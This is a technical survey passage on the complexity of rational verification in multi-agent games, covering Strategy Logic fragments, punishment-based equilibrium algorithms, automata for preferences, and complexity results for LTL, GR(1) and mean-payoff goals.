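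Adding a leader can add a quantifier alternation. Suppose agent 1 announces its strategy and the designer wants φ to hold in every equilibrium among the other agents. The formula then starts with ∃x₁ for agent 1's strategy, continues with ∀ for the other agents' strategies, and needs another ∃ for a profitable deviation whenever φ fails. With two alternations, the general theorem gives only a 3EXPTIME upper bound.

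Any algorithm for E-Nash needs double exponential time in the worst case, because temporal synthesis reduces to it. In temporal synthesis, a system chooses outputs and its environment chooses inputs, and the question is whether the system has a strategy that makes an LTL formula ψ true for every sequence of inputs. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

To turn it into E-Nash, let the system be agent 1 with goal ψ and the environment be agent 2 with goal ¬ψ. The specification is also ψ.

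- Suppose the system has a strategy that makes ψ true for all inputs. Combine it with any strategy of the environment. Agent 1 reaches its goal, and agent 2 can't reach ¬ψ by deviating. This is an equilibrium that satisfies ψ.
- Conversely, suppose an equilibrium satisfies ψ. Agent 2's goal fails, so none of its deviations leads to ¬ψ. Agent 1's strategy therefore makes ψ true whatever the environment does, which solves the synthesis problem.

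In the same game, A-Nash holds for ¬ψ exactly when E-Nash fails for ψ, so A-Nash is equally hard. The reduction needs only two agents with opposite goals, so the difficulty already arises when they compete over a single LTL formula. This is why weaker goal languages can reduce the complexity of the check.

### The one-goal fragment

Some formulas with many switches are no harder than E-Nash. To describe them, Mogavero and colleagues use "goal" for a complete set of bindings followed by a temporal formula, such as (1, x)(2, y) **GF** a. We call this a *bound formula* to distinguish it from an agent's goal. It describes one play and a condition on that play. In the *one-goal* fragment, each block of quantifiers governs a single bound formula. In the *Boolean-goal* fragment, a block may govern several, joined by "and", "or" and "not".

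The one-goal fragment includes all of ATL* and goes further. An example is

∀x ∃y ∀z (1, x)(2, y)(3, z) **X** p.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 each choose one of two actions, and p holds in the next state exactly when their actions match. The formula is true in this game because y can copy x whatever agent 3 does. Mogavero and colleagues construct a second game where the formula is false but every ATL* formula keeps its truth value. Therefore, no ATL* formula can express the same property.

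In the one-goal fragment, the y in ∀x ∃y does not have to depend on all of x. If a suitable y exists for every x, then we can also choose y one history at a time, so that its action after each history depends only on x's action after that same history.

Mogavero and colleagues make this precise with a *dependence map*, a function that takes the strategies quantified by ∀ and returns those quantified by ∃. Each strategy it returns may depend only on strategies quantified earlier in the formula. The map is *elementary* if it splits into a separate rule for each history. With two actions, 0 and 1, there are four rules for ∀x ∃y at one history: always play 0, always play 1, copy x, or play the opposite of x. For three histories, this gives 4³ = 64 elementary maps. There are 8 ways to fix x on the three histories and 8 ways to choose y for each, so there are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, dependence maps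 in total.

To prove that the elementary maps suffice, Mogavero and colleagues use an auxiliary game on the original game's states. At each state, the first player picks a rule of this kind for the ∃ strategies. The second player sees the rule and picks actions for the ∀ strategies. The rule and these actions determine the next state. The first player wins if the resulting play satisfies the temporal formula.

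One of the two players has a winning scheme. If the first player has one, the rules it chooses form an elementary map, so the formula is true. If the second player has one, we can convert that player's replies into rules for the negated formula, with ∃ and ∀ swapped, so the original formula is false even when strategies may depend on everything.

This also gives a faster algorithm. We label each tree node with a single rule that covers the whole block of quantifiers, rather than projecting strategies away one block at a time. A universal automaton then sends copies along all combinations of actions for the ∀ strategies and checks the temporal formula on every branch. We nondeterminise only once, at the end. This step and the translation from LTL each add one exponential, so the blow-up is doubly exponential whatever the alternation number, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

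The history-by-history property also helps with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in at least one game. No algorithm can decide this for full Strategy Logic. *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2012) shows that satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete for one-goal formulas, the same complexity as checking such a formula in a given game.

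### A counterexample with two plays

The property fails once a formula compares two plays. Mogavero and colleagues show this with the same game of *off* and *on* and the formula

∀x ∃y ( [ (1, x) **X** p ↔ (1, y) **X** ¬p ] ∧ [ (1, x) **XX** p ↔ (1, y) **XX** p ] ).

The formula means that for every x there is a y whose play differs from the play of x after one step and agrees with it after two. This is true because, given x, we can choose a y that makes the opposite first choice and then the same second choice that x makes in x's own play.

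Now try to choose y history by history. Consider two versions of x that differ only after the history *off, on*:

| | x after *off* | x after *off, on* | x after *off, off* | Required: y after *off* | Required: y after *off, off* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | on | on | on | off | on |
| Second version | on | off | on | off | off |

The play of y goes through *off, off*. There, an elementary map can use only what x prescribes after *off, off*, which is the same in both versions. The map must therefore return the same action for both, but the formula requires two different actions. Letting the map also use x's action after the earlier history *off* doesn't help, since that is the same too. The required action depends on what x prescribes on a branch that the play of y has already left.

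With only one bound formula, this conflict can't arise, because there is only one play to get right. The failure also depends on how we write the condition. Mogavero and colleagues point out that the formula above is equivalent to a statement about which plays exist: p can hold after both one step and two steps exactly when it can hold after two but not one, and it can hold after one but not two exactly when it can hold after neither. In that form, no ∃ comes after a ∀, so the formula is true under the history-by-history reading. Two formulas with the same ordinary meaning can therefore have different truth values under this reading.

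Nash equilibrium needs a Boolean combination of goals because it compares the outcome with the plays that result from deviations. The counterexample doesn't affect the truth of the E-Nash formula, because the formula's ∃ quantifiers all come first and so can't depend on an earlier ∀ strategy. But the one-goal algorithm no longer applies. Its auxiliary game follows a single play, whereas an equilibrium check requires agent 2's strategy to prescribe the same action after a shared history in the outcome and in every deviation by agent 1.

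Mogavero and colleagues left open whether the Boolean-goal fragment as a whole is also non-elementary. Bouyer, Gardy and Markey proved in 2015 that it is, even for finite games. This doesn't raise the complexity of E-Nash, which always has one switch. The Boolean-goal fragment lies inside the nested-goal fragment, where k switches lead to at most k + 1 exponentials, so a non-elementary family of formulas must use an unbounded number of switches.

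### Changing what strategies may depend on

We can also make the history-by-history condition part of what a formula means, instead of a property to prove, which is useful in practice. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe a scheduler that decides which of two subprograms handles the next input. The first leaks secret information unless the input is even, and the second leaks unless it is odd. A logic that only requires a safe run to exist for each input sequence accepts this system, because the choice of run can depend on the whole sequence. A real scheduler must choose before the input arrives, so it can't prevent the leak.

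In HyperATL*, Beutner and Finkbeiner's logic, a strategy can depend only on what has happened so far. Model checking is still hard, and their lower-bound proof encodes a counter that runs up to a doubly exponential number inside a single strategy quantifier.

Gardy and colleagues show that restricting the dependences in Strategy Logic can leave a formula and its negation both false. The *off* and *on* formula, for example, is false under the history-by-history reading, as the table shows. Its negation, which starts with ∃x ∀y, is false under the ordinary reading, and restricting the choice of strategies can't make it true. A tool that uses the history-by-history reading therefore can't in general decide a formula by checking its negation and reversing the answer, as we did for A-Nash.

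Gardy and colleagues also found an error in a published proof that the ordinary and history-by-history readings agree for formulas that join bound formulas only by "and", or only by "or". The proof used an auxiliary game in which the player for ∃ could see earlier actions of strategies that the formula quantifies later. This extra information makes no difference for a single bound formula, but it does for several.

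A separate reading, with *timeline dependences*, allows this extra information. A strategy quantified by ∃ may still use the ∀ strategies quantified before it along the current history. It may also use what *all* ∀ strategies did at previous steps of that history, including those quantified later in the formula.

Consider a game where agent 1 first goes left or right, and agent 2 then chooses between an end state with p and one with q. The formula

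∃y ∀x ∃z ( (1, x)(2, y) **F** p ∧ (1, z)(2, y) **F** q )

is false under the ordinary reading. Since x may go either way, y must choose p on both sides, and then no z can reach q. With timeline dependences it is true. After the first step, y may depend on which way x went, so it chooses p on that side and q on the other, and z goes to the other side. The *off* and *on* formula shows the opposite pattern, since it is true under the ordinary reading and false with timeline dependences. The new reading is therefore neither stricter nor looser than the old one, and a designer has to decide which of them matches the real agents.

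For one class of formulas, timeline dependences restore the usual behaviour of negation and bring the complexity down to 2EXPTIME-complete. A formula belongs to this class if the combinations of truth values for its bound formulas that make it true meet one condition. When any two of these combinations swap values at any set of positions, at least one of the two results must also make the formula true. Formulas that use only "and" or only "or" meet this condition.

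The Nash formula for two agents does not. Gardy and colleagues start from two combinations that it accepts and exchange the values in the two deviation columns:

| | Deviation by 1 reaches γ₁ | Outcome satisfies γ₁ | Deviation by 2 reaches γ₂ | Outcome satisfies γ₂ | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 can win | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Only agent 2 can win | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
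| First row after the exchange | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second row after the exchange | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Agent 2 gains by deviating in the third row, and agent 1 gains by deviating in the fourth. The usual Nash formula is therefore outside the class, although Gardy and colleagues claim this only for the formula as written. This loses little for E-Nash, because the ordinary reading already gives 2EXPTIME.

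### Eliminating quantifiers without complementation

The lower bounds hold for every algorithm, but particular formulas may allow a more efficient way to handle alternating quantifiers. Akshay and colleagues remove ∃ from an alternating automaton by merging only the states whose guesses could conflict, and their method has a counterpart for ∀. With both, they can eliminate a sequence of alternating quantifiers without complementing the automaton between steps.

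For ∀, the conflicts come from "or" instead of "and". Their example, with different letters, is

**G** (t ∧ (**X** r ∨ **X** ¬r)).

Suppose a formula requires, for all choices of r, that t is true at every step and that r is either true or false at the next one. The condition on r always holds, so the formula only requires t at every step. An alternating automaton checks the condition on r by choosing between two states, one that tests r and one that tests ¬r. If we quantify over r in each state separately, each state must succeed for both values of r, which is impossible, so the automaton rejects every sequence. Merging the two states gives one that tests r ∨ ¬r, which succeeds for both values.

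No merging is needed for ∃ in a nondeterministic automaton or for ∀ in a universal one. Between these extremes, the saving depends on how many states conflict. If most do, the merged automaton can be about as large as the one a full conversion would produce. Akshay and colleagues also note that the final emptiness test remains computationally demanding.

Like the algorithm for ∃, the algorithm for ∀ covers only alternating *safety* automata on infinite sequences, which have no real acceptance condition. Such an automaton can check **G** ¬crash, because a violation shows up after finitely many steps, but it can't check **GF** a or **GF** b, the goals in the token game. The gain for strategy quantifiers is therefore still unknown.

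## A cheaper route through punishment and single plays

A strategy tree labels every history, but only one branch is the outcome. The labels off that branch matter only because they can stop an agent from gaining by deviating. So instead of searching for a whole tree, we can search for a single play and check, for each agent, that the others could punish that agent for leaving it. Each check is a game between two sides with opposite aims.

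### When a play is an equilibrium outcome

In a turn-based game, a play π is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every agent i, the other agents have a joint strategy τᵢ with two properties:

- the others can follow π while using τᵢ;
- agent i prefers none of the plays that are possible against τᵢ to π.

With yes-or-no goals, the second property holds if π satisfies γᵢ. If π fails γᵢ, every play possible against τᵢ must also fail γᵢ, so τᵢ has to be a punishment strategy. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) proves the statement for much more general preferences, with a short proof.

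One direction is immediate. If π is the outcome of an equilibrium, the equilibrium strategies of all agents except i already have both properties.

For the other direction, suppose we have found a suitable τᵢ for each agent independently. We combine them into one protocol in which everyone follows π until the play leaves it. The owner of the last shared state must have caused the deviation, because nobody else had a choice there. If that owner is agent i, the others play τᵢ from then on.

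The outcome of this protocol is π. If agent i deviates and produces a different play ρ, the others followed π until the deviation, which is consistent with τᵢ, and played τᵢ afterwards. So ρ is possible against τᵢ, and agent i doesn't prefer it to π. The instructions for different deviators can't conflict, because two histories that leave π at different points, or in different directions, have no common continuation.

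For parity goals, we can express the condition in terms of states. The *punishment region* of agent i is the set of states from which the others can make γᵢ fail whatever agent i does. A parity condition does not depend on any finite prefix of the play, so it doesn't matter how the play reached such a state. A play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it stays inside the punishment region of every agent whose goal fails on it.

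In the token game, agent 2 can punish agent 1 from b by keeping the token for ever, but not from a, where agent 1 can keep it instead. Agent 1's punishment region is therefore {b}, and agent 2's is {a} by the same reasoning. In equilibrium, a play on which only agent 2 loses has to stay at a for ever. A play on which only agent 1 loses would have to stay at b for ever, which is impossible because the token starts at a. Both agents can't lose, because the play would have to stay in both regions and they share no state. The equilibrium outcomes are therefore the play that stays at a for ever and the plays on which both agents win, the same as before.

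### Simultaneous moves and the list of suspects

The proof depends on knowing which agent deviated from π. When agents move simultaneously and observe only states, it may be unclear which of several agents caused an unexpected state, and the others may have to punish all the suspects at once.

Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, chose this convention because the components of a distributed system often see only the effects of one another's actions. They turn the search for an equilibrium into a turn-based game between two new players, the *suspect game*. We can call these players the proposer and the objector. A position consists of a state and a list of suspects, which at first contains every agent. Each round has three steps:

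1. The proposer names an action for every agent.
2. The objector sees these actions and picks the next state. It can accept the state that the actions lead to, or pick another one that some agent could have reached by changing only its own action.
3. Every agent who couldn't have brought about this state alone comes off the list.

If the objector accepts, no agent is removed from the list, because each could have brought about the proposed state by following the proposal. Let π be the play that results if the objector always accepts. The proposer wins if no agent who stays on the list forever prefers the actual play to π. A play π is an equilibrium outcome exactly when the proposer has a winning strategy that produces π if the objector always accepts.

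In a turn-based game, the first objection leaves only one suspect, the owner of the state. The three-player game with the merged state shows what can go wrong when two suspects remain. The proposer wants the play to go straight to the dead end, but the objector moves to the merged state instead. Either player 1 or player 2 could have caused this move, so both are suspects. The proposer must now choose an opponent for player 3. If it chooses player 1, the objector moves to the state where p holds, which player 1 could have reached by changing its letter. Player 1 is still a suspect and has gained. If the proposer chooses player 2, the objector moves to the state where q holds, and player 2 gains in the same way. When s and s′ are separate, only one suspect remains once the play reaches either state, and the proposer can make player 3 choose the other player as its opponent.

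The reduction also cuts the running time for goals given as Büchi automata, from doubly exponential in Fisman and colleagues' algorithm to single exponential in Bouyer and colleagues'.

### From punishment regions to a path search

Gutierrez and colleagues use punishment regions in an algorithm for games with LTL goals and simultaneous moves. Their strategies observe joint actions, so the agents always know who deviated and don't need a list of suspects. The algorithm has five steps:

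1. Convert each goal γᵢ into a deterministic parity word automaton, and run all these automata alongside the game graph. A state of the enlarged game records the old state and the current state of each automaton, whose colours now express the goals.
2. Guess the set W of winners. The other agents are the losers.
3. For each loser j, solve a parity game to find its punishment region.
4. Delete every state outside the punishment region of some loser. Also delete every joint action from which a loser could leave its own region by changing only its own action.
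5. Search the remaining graph for an infinite path from the starting state that satisfies φ and the goals of all agents in W.

E-Nash holds for φ if and only if the search in step 5 succeeds for some W. A-Nash follows by duality, as before.

In the parity game of step 3, the others choose their actions first, and agent j then replies. Agent j therefore has the same advantage as a deviator in the definition of Nash equilibrium, who responds to strategies that are already fixed. This order explains why the heads-or-tails game has no equilibrium. Whichever agent moves second can always pick the winning side, so the starting state is in neither agent's punishment region. The starting state is therefore deleted for any W that leaves out an agent, and if W contains both agents, no path satisfies both goals.

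Step 4 has to delete actions as well as states. A joint action may lead to a state where the others can punish agent j, even though agent j could choose a different action and reach a state where they cannot. Agent j would then have a profitable deviation from that joint action.

The path in step 5 must satisfy several parity conditions at once, which a single colouring usually can't express. Gutierrez and colleagues use a *Streett condition*, a list of requirements of the form "if some state in E recurs infinitely often, so does some state in C". A parity condition becomes one requirement for each odd colour, namely that if that colour recurs, so does a smaller even colour. We combine the winners' conditions by joining their lists, and can then search for a suitable path in polynomial time.

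### The algorithm on the token game

The goals of the token game are already colours on its two states, so we can skip step 1. Agent 1's goal becomes the requirement "if b recurs, so does a", and agent 2's becomes "if a recurs, so does b". Together, these requirements express φ on the original two states, which no colouring can do.

| Guessed winners | What remains after deletion | Path that satisfies the winners | φ |
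|---|---|---|---|
| both agents | the whole graph | a, b, a, b, … | holds |
| agent 1 only | a, with the action "keep" | a, a, a, … | fails |
| agent 2 only | b, with the action "keep" | none, because the start is gone | – |
| neither | nothing | none | – |

E-Nash holds because of the first row, and the second row gives the counterexample to A-Nash. Each check requires finding a path in a graph with at most two states, whereas the direct tree automaton had nine states before nondeterminisation.

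The algorithm can also return the strategies. Each agent needs a machine that stores the current state of the game, the position along the path the search found, and which agent deviated, if any. The machine follows the path until a loser deviates, then switches to the punishment strategy from that loser's parity game. That strategy needs no further memory, because parity games have positional winning strategies. If a winner deviates, the others can do anything, since the winner has nothing to gain.

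The path can also be short. For goals that depend only on which states a play visits and which it visits infinitely often, Bouyer and colleagues show that every equilibrium outcome has a counterpart that each agent regards as equally good and that is a *lasso*, a finite beginning followed by a cycle that repeats forever. In a game with N states, each of the two parts has at most N² states. The play a, b, a, b, … is a lasso with an empty beginning.

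A loser's punishment region doesn't depend on who the other losers are, so we need to solve only one parity game per agent, although the path search may have to run for every set W. The total time is polynomial in the size of the original game graph, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the lengths of the goals. This method is still in 2EXPTIME, like the tree automaton method, but it consists of standard tasks for which fast programs exist, and Gutierrez and colleagues built their tool on it.

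### Preferences as automata that compare two plays

Yes-or-no goals can't express that an agent wants to arrive early or prefers one target to another. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2025) represents each agent's preferences directly with a deterministic parity word automaton. The automaton reads two plays together, one pair of states at a time, and accepts the pair (π, ρ) if the agent prefers ρ to π.

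Such an automaton can express any goal that an automaton on plays can express. It can also express a preference for reaching a target in fewer steps, several goals ranked by importance, and partial orders in which some plays are incomparable. It can't in general compare long-run averages. The preferences don't have to be transitive, but they should be strict. If the automaton accepted whenever ρ is *at least as good* as π, it would accept (π, π), so every agent would count as gaining by changing nothing and no equilibrium could exist.

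For agent 1 in the token game, the automaton should accept (π, ρ) when π visits a only finitely often and ρ visits it infinitely often. Three states are enough, one for each kind of pair that the automaton may just have read:

| Position in π | Position in ρ | State | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a or b | *old* | 1 |
| b | a | *new* | 2 |
| b | b | *neither* | 3 |

The initial state is *neither*. As before, the smallest recurring colour determines acceptance, although both papers on these preferences use the largest. If π visits a infinitely often, colour 1 recurs and the automaton rejects, because π already satisfies agent 1's goal. Otherwise, it accepts exactly when colour 2 recurs, which means that ρ visits a infinitely often. For agent 2, we exchange a and b in the table.

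With these richer preferences, even a turn-based game may have no equilibrium, so the existence question is no longer trivial for such games. In an example by Bruyère and Raskin, a single agent can stay at one state or move to a target and remain there. It wants to leave as late as possible, but never leaving is the worst result. No plan is optimal, because the agent can always improve on leaving after k steps by waiting one more step, and leaving at any time is better than staying forever.

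### Testing a given play

Suppose we already have a lasso π and want to know whether it is an equilibrium outcome. For each agent i, Bruyère and Raskin build a parity game in which agent i plays against all the others. Its positions combine a state of the game with a state of an automaton that compares the play so far with π. The others win if agent i doesn't prefer the finished play to π. The lasso is an equilibrium outcome exactly when two conditions hold for every agent i:

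- agent i doesn't prefer π to itself;
- the others win the parity game from every position along π where agent i has to move.

Conversely, every parity game reduces to such a test in polynomial time, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

Checking a complete protocol is harder, even though the protocol contains more information. Bruyère and Raskin prove that membership is PSPACE-complete when the protocol consists of one finite-state machine per agent. The difficulty comes from the machines' combined memory, since 20 machines with two states each can be in about a million joint configurations. In the hardness proof, each machine stores one tape cell of a Turing machine with limited space. Another agent decides whether to start the computation, and gains from starting it if and only if the Turing machine accepts.

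The same paper uses a game with two provers and a challenger to decide whether any equilibrium exists. The first prover builds π step by step. The challenger may deviate at any point, and the second prover then tries to punish the deviation. The first prover must not see whether the challenger has deviated, because it could then change π to make the deviation look unprofitable. Each position records the states of all agents' preference automata, so the number of positions grows with the product of the automata's sizes. The resulting algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the number of agents.

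### A word automaton for equilibrium outcomes

Bruyère and colleagues replace this game with an alternating parity word automaton that reads π and accepts it exactly when π is an equilibrium outcome. They start from a simpler automaton for the *value* of agent i's opponents. This value is the set of plays π for which the opponents have a strategy that prevents agent i from obtaining any play it prefers to π.

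While the automaton reads π, its copies follow possible alternative plays ρ. A state (v, u, q) records the current position v in π, the current position u in ρ, and the state q of agent i's preference automaton. When the automaton reads the next state v′ of π:

- it rejects if the game has no move from v to v′;
- if agent i owns u, it sends a copy for every possible next position of ρ ("and");
- if another agent owns u, it chooses one next position of ρ ("or");
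- in each copy, q changes as the preference automaton prescribes for the pair (v, u).

Each state's colour is the colour of q plus 1, because the test succeeds when agent i does *not* prefer ρ. An extra initial state checks that π begins at the game's starting state, so the automaton has 1 + |V|²·|Aᵢ| states in total, where |V| is the number of game states and |Aᵢ| is the number of states in the preference automaton. For the token game, this gives 1 + 2²·3 = 13.

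In the automaton for agent 1, for example, the state (b, a, *old*) means that π is at b and ρ is at a. If π moves to a next, the transition is (a, a, *new*) ∧ (a, b, *new*), since agent 1 owns a and may keep or pass the token. From (a, b, *old*), if π moves to b next, the transition is (b, a, *old*) ∨ (b, b, *old*), since agent 2 chooses the move from b.

This automaton accepts a, b, a, b, … because π keeps returning to a and colour 2 recurs on every branch. It rejects a, b, b, b, … because one of its copies follows the alternative in which agent 1 always keeps the token. From the second step on, that copy compares b in π with a in ρ, so colour 3 recurs for ever.

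The value automaton for agent 2 is not a correct test for equilibrium, because it checks the second property from the characterisation but not the first. For example, it accepts a, b, a, a, a, …, which isn't an equilibrium outcome. This play belongs to the value because agent 1 can punish agent 2 by keeping the token from the start. But agent 1 can't use that punishment in a protocol with this outcome, because the outcome requires agent 1 to pass the token once.

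Bruyère and colleagues correct this with a flag that records whether ρ is still identical to π. While it is, the other agents have to follow π. At a state that agent i owns, the automaton sends one copy along π and one copy along every other available move. In the latter copies the flag changes, and from then on they behave as in the value automaton. The effect on a, b, a, a, a, … is:

| Position in π | ρ without the flag | Colour | ρ with the flag, if agent 2 keeps the token | Colour |
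|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 4 | a | 4 |
| b | a | 2 | b | 2 |
| a | a | 4 | b | 3 |
| a, from then on | a | 4 | b | 3 |

The automaton accepts without the flag, because the smallest recurring colour is 4, but rejects with it, because one branch has colour 3 forever.

The flag doubles the number of states apart from the initial one, from 13 to 25 in the token game. Six of these have the flag for "identical" but different positions in π and ρ, which can't happen, so 19 remain. The automaton for agent 1 now accepts the plays that satisfy **GF** a, and the one for agent 2 accepts those that satisfy **G** a ∨ **GF** b. Their intersection is

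**G** a ∨ (**GF** a ∧ **GF** b),

the formula that we derived from ψ_NE by hand.

The intersection needs O(|V|²·|Aᵢ|) states for each agent i, and these terms are added across agents rather than multiplied as in the earlier method. With ten agents and three-state preference automata, a joint record of all preference states has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible values, whereas each copy of the new automaton tracks only one agent's preferences. Because the game is turn-based, the punishments found by separate copies can always be combined into one protocol.

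An equilibrium exists exactly when this automaton accepts some play. An equivalent nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially larger, but the algorithm doesn't have to build all of it. Each state fits in polynomial memory, and testing nonemptiness on infinite sequences means searching for a lasso. The algorithm can guess the lasso step by step, storing only the current state, one earlier state to which it must return, and a little bookkeeping. This doesn't work for tree automata, because their emptiness test is a game with many branches rather than a search for one path.

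The existence problem is therefore in PSPACE, which improves on the earlier 2EXPTIME bound. It is also PSPACE-hard, even with a single agent, so Bruyère and colleagues have settled its complexity. If an equilibrium exists, there is one in which every strategy is a finite-state machine. The improvement applies only to questions about given games, since the same preferences make one form of synthesis undecidable.

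### Why LTL goals remain harder

This result is consistent with the 2EXPTIME-completeness of rational verification with LTL goals, because the complexity is measured against different inputs. Bruyère and colleagues assume that each agent's preferences are given as a deterministic automaton, and count its states as part of the input. An LTL goal of length n may need a deterministic automaton with doubly exponentially many states. Building that automaton and then using memory polynomial in its size would take memory doubly exponential in n, which is a weaker guarantee than 2EXPTIME.

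We can't avoid the blow-up by using a smaller nondeterministic automaton for the preferences, because deviations that begin the same way would have to share the automaton's guesses, as with *fails i* in the tree automaton.

The specification φ doesn't have this problem, because it concerns only π, which the automaton reads as a fixed input. An LTL formula has an alternating word automaton of linear size, which we can intersect with the automaton for equilibrium outcomes. E-Nash with an LTL specification is therefore still PSPACE-complete if the preferences are given as automata, and by duality so is A-Nash.

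## How the cost changes with goals, chance and hidden information

The complexity of rational verification depends heavily on the language used for the agents' goals. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, in PSPACE when preferences are given as deterministic automata, and solvable in polynomial time for some simple goals. Random events and hidden information can make the problem harder, and in some combinations they make it undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

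### Complexity by goal language

Published results are hard to compare because they measure cost relative to different inputs and often address different questions. Bouyer and colleagues study simultaneous games given *explicitly*, by a table with the next state for every state and joint action. Instead of using a specification φ, they require some agents to win and others to lose. If φ is in the same language as the goals, we can still check it this way, again by adding an agent with one action and the goal φ, and requiring that agent to win.

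Besides Büchi and parity goals, they cover *reachability* (visit a target state at least once), *safety* (never visit a bad state), *co-Büchi* (visit bad states only finitely often) and *Muller* goals, which list the sets of colours that may occur infinitely often.

In *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2021) give each agent a finite automaton, and the agent reaches its goal once its automaton accepts a finite prefix of the play. Their games have no separate graph. At each step, every agent picks a letter from its own alphabet, and the automata read the combined letters.

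*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* covers two further kinds of goal. GR(1), short for general reactivity of rank 1, is the part of LTL that consists of formulas of the form

(**GF** ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ **GF** ψₘ) → (**GF** θ₁ ∧ … ∧ **GF** θₙ),

where each ψ and θ describes a single state. With *mean-payoff* goals, every state gives each agent a number, and each agent wants a high long-run average.

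| Goals | Question | Model | Input measured | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | some agents must win | turn-based, explicit | game graph | PTIME | Ummels, cited by Bouyer and colleagues |
| Büchi | given winners and losers | simultaneous, explicit | transition table | PTIME-complete | Bouyer and colleagues |
| reachability, safety, co-Büchi | given winners and losers | simultaneous, explicit | transition table | NP-complete | Bouyer and colleagues |
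| parity | given winners and losers | simultaneous, explicit | transition table | between NP and PSPACE | Bouyer and colleagues |
| Muller | given winners and losers | simultaneous, explicit | transition table and goals | PSPACE-complete | Bouyer and colleagues |
| finite automata | exactly the agents in W win | simultaneous, compact | total size of the automata | PSPACE-complete | Rajasekaran and Vardi |
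| GR(1) | E-Nash, φ in GR(1) | simultaneous, explicit | game, goals and φ | polynomial for a fixed number of agents | *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* |
| GR(1) | E-Nash, φ in LTL | simultaneous, explicit | game, goals and φ | PSPACE-complete | *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* |
| mean payoff | E-Nash, φ in GR(1) | simultaneous, explicit | game, weights and φ | NP-complete | *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* |
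| mean payoff | E-Nash, φ in LTL | simultaneous, explicit | game, weights and φ | PSPACE-complete | *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* |
| LTL | E-Nash, φ in LTL | simultaneous, explicit or compact | game, goals and φ | 2EXPTIME-complete | *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* |

The parity problem is complete for the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using a single batch of NP queries.

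Büchi goals are easier than reachability goals, even though they require infinitely many visits to a target state rather than one. Suppose a play passes through a series of forks and then ends in a state it can't leave, and each agent's goal is for the play to take at least one of several branches. Choosing the branches so that every agent wins amounts to the satisfiability problem of propositional logic, which is NP-complete. With Büchi goals, only the states that the play keeps returning to matter. A play that can return to a fork can alternate between its branches, so it doesn't have to choose one.

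Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, shows that finding an equilibrium with at least a given number of winners is no harder than finding one whose winners are fixed in advance. The paper also considers finding an equilibrium where no play, even one that isn't an equilibrium outcome, lets all the same players win and at least one more. With Büchi goals, this problem can also be solved in polynomial time. For reachability, safety, co-Büchi and parity goals, the known algorithm has to solve a sequence of NP problems, with later ones depending on earlier answers.

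### Why GR(1) goals avoid the double exponential

The algorithm for LTL goals converts each goal into a deterministic parity automaton, which may have doubly exponentially many states. A GR(1) goal needs only two counters. One advances when ψ₁ holds, then when ψ₂ holds, and so on up to ψₘ, then starts a new round. It completes infinitely many rounds exactly when every ψ holds infinitely often. The other counter does the same for θ₁ to θₙ. The goal fails only if the ψ counter completes infinitely many rounds and the θ counter doesn't. Three colours express this condition: 0 when the θ counter completes a round, 1 when only the ψ counter does, and 2 otherwise.

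*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* uses counters with m + 1 and n + 1 positions. Suppose a warehouse robot wants to keep serving two loading bays if the aisle keeps becoming clear, which we write as **GF** clear → (**GF** d₁ ∧ **GF** d₂). Here m = 1 and n = 2, so the counters have 2 · 3 = 6 combinations of positions. With so few states and colours, we can compute the robot's punishment region in polynomial time.

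The rest of the algorithm is the same as for LTL goals and ends with the search for a path that satisfies φ and the winners' goals. If φ is an LTL formula, this search is ordinary model checking and needs polynomial memory. We can't avoid this memory requirement, because if every agent has a trivially true goal, every play is an equilibrium outcome and E-Nash amounts to checking whether some play satisfies φ. If φ is also in GR(1), each formula becomes one requirement of a Streett condition, and the search takes time polynomial in the size of the enlarged graph.

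That graph has to store the counters of all the winners at once. If each winner's counters have 6 combinations, two winners multiply the number of states by 36, and ten winners by about 60 million. The paper calls the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents, which normally means that the number of agents affects only a separate factor in the running time. In the paper's bound, however, the number of agents is an exponent on the length of the goals. The running time is therefore polynomial for any fixed number of agents, but the degree of the polynomial rises as agents are added.

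GR(1) as defined here also excludes some common requirements, such as **G** ¬crash. To express it, we can add a flag to the game's state that records whether a crash has ever happened, and then require **GF** ¬flag. Similarly, to require that the token stay at position a for two consecutive steps infinitely often, we need a game state that records the previous position.

### Mean payoff as a path search

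An agent's payoff on a play is the limit of its average reward over the first n states as n grows, or the lower limit if the averages do not converge. Suppose agent 1 in the token game receives 1 when the token is at a and 0 when it is at b, and agent 2 receives the reverse. If both agents always pass, each has a payoff of ½.

Punishment regions now become *punishment values*. An agent's punishment value at a state is the highest average it can secure from there while all the others work against it:

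| | From a | From b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 |

A play is an equilibrium outcome if no agent could reach, by deviating once, a state where its punishment value exceeds its payoff on the play. This gives the following algorithm:

1. Compute all the punishment values.
2. Guess a threshold zᵢ for each agent i from its list of punishment values.
3. Delete every state where some agent's punishment value is above its threshold, and every joint action from which an agent could reach such a state by changing only its own action. (The paper prints the inequality for states the wrong way round.)
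4. Search for a path that satisfies φ and gives every agent i at least zᵢ.

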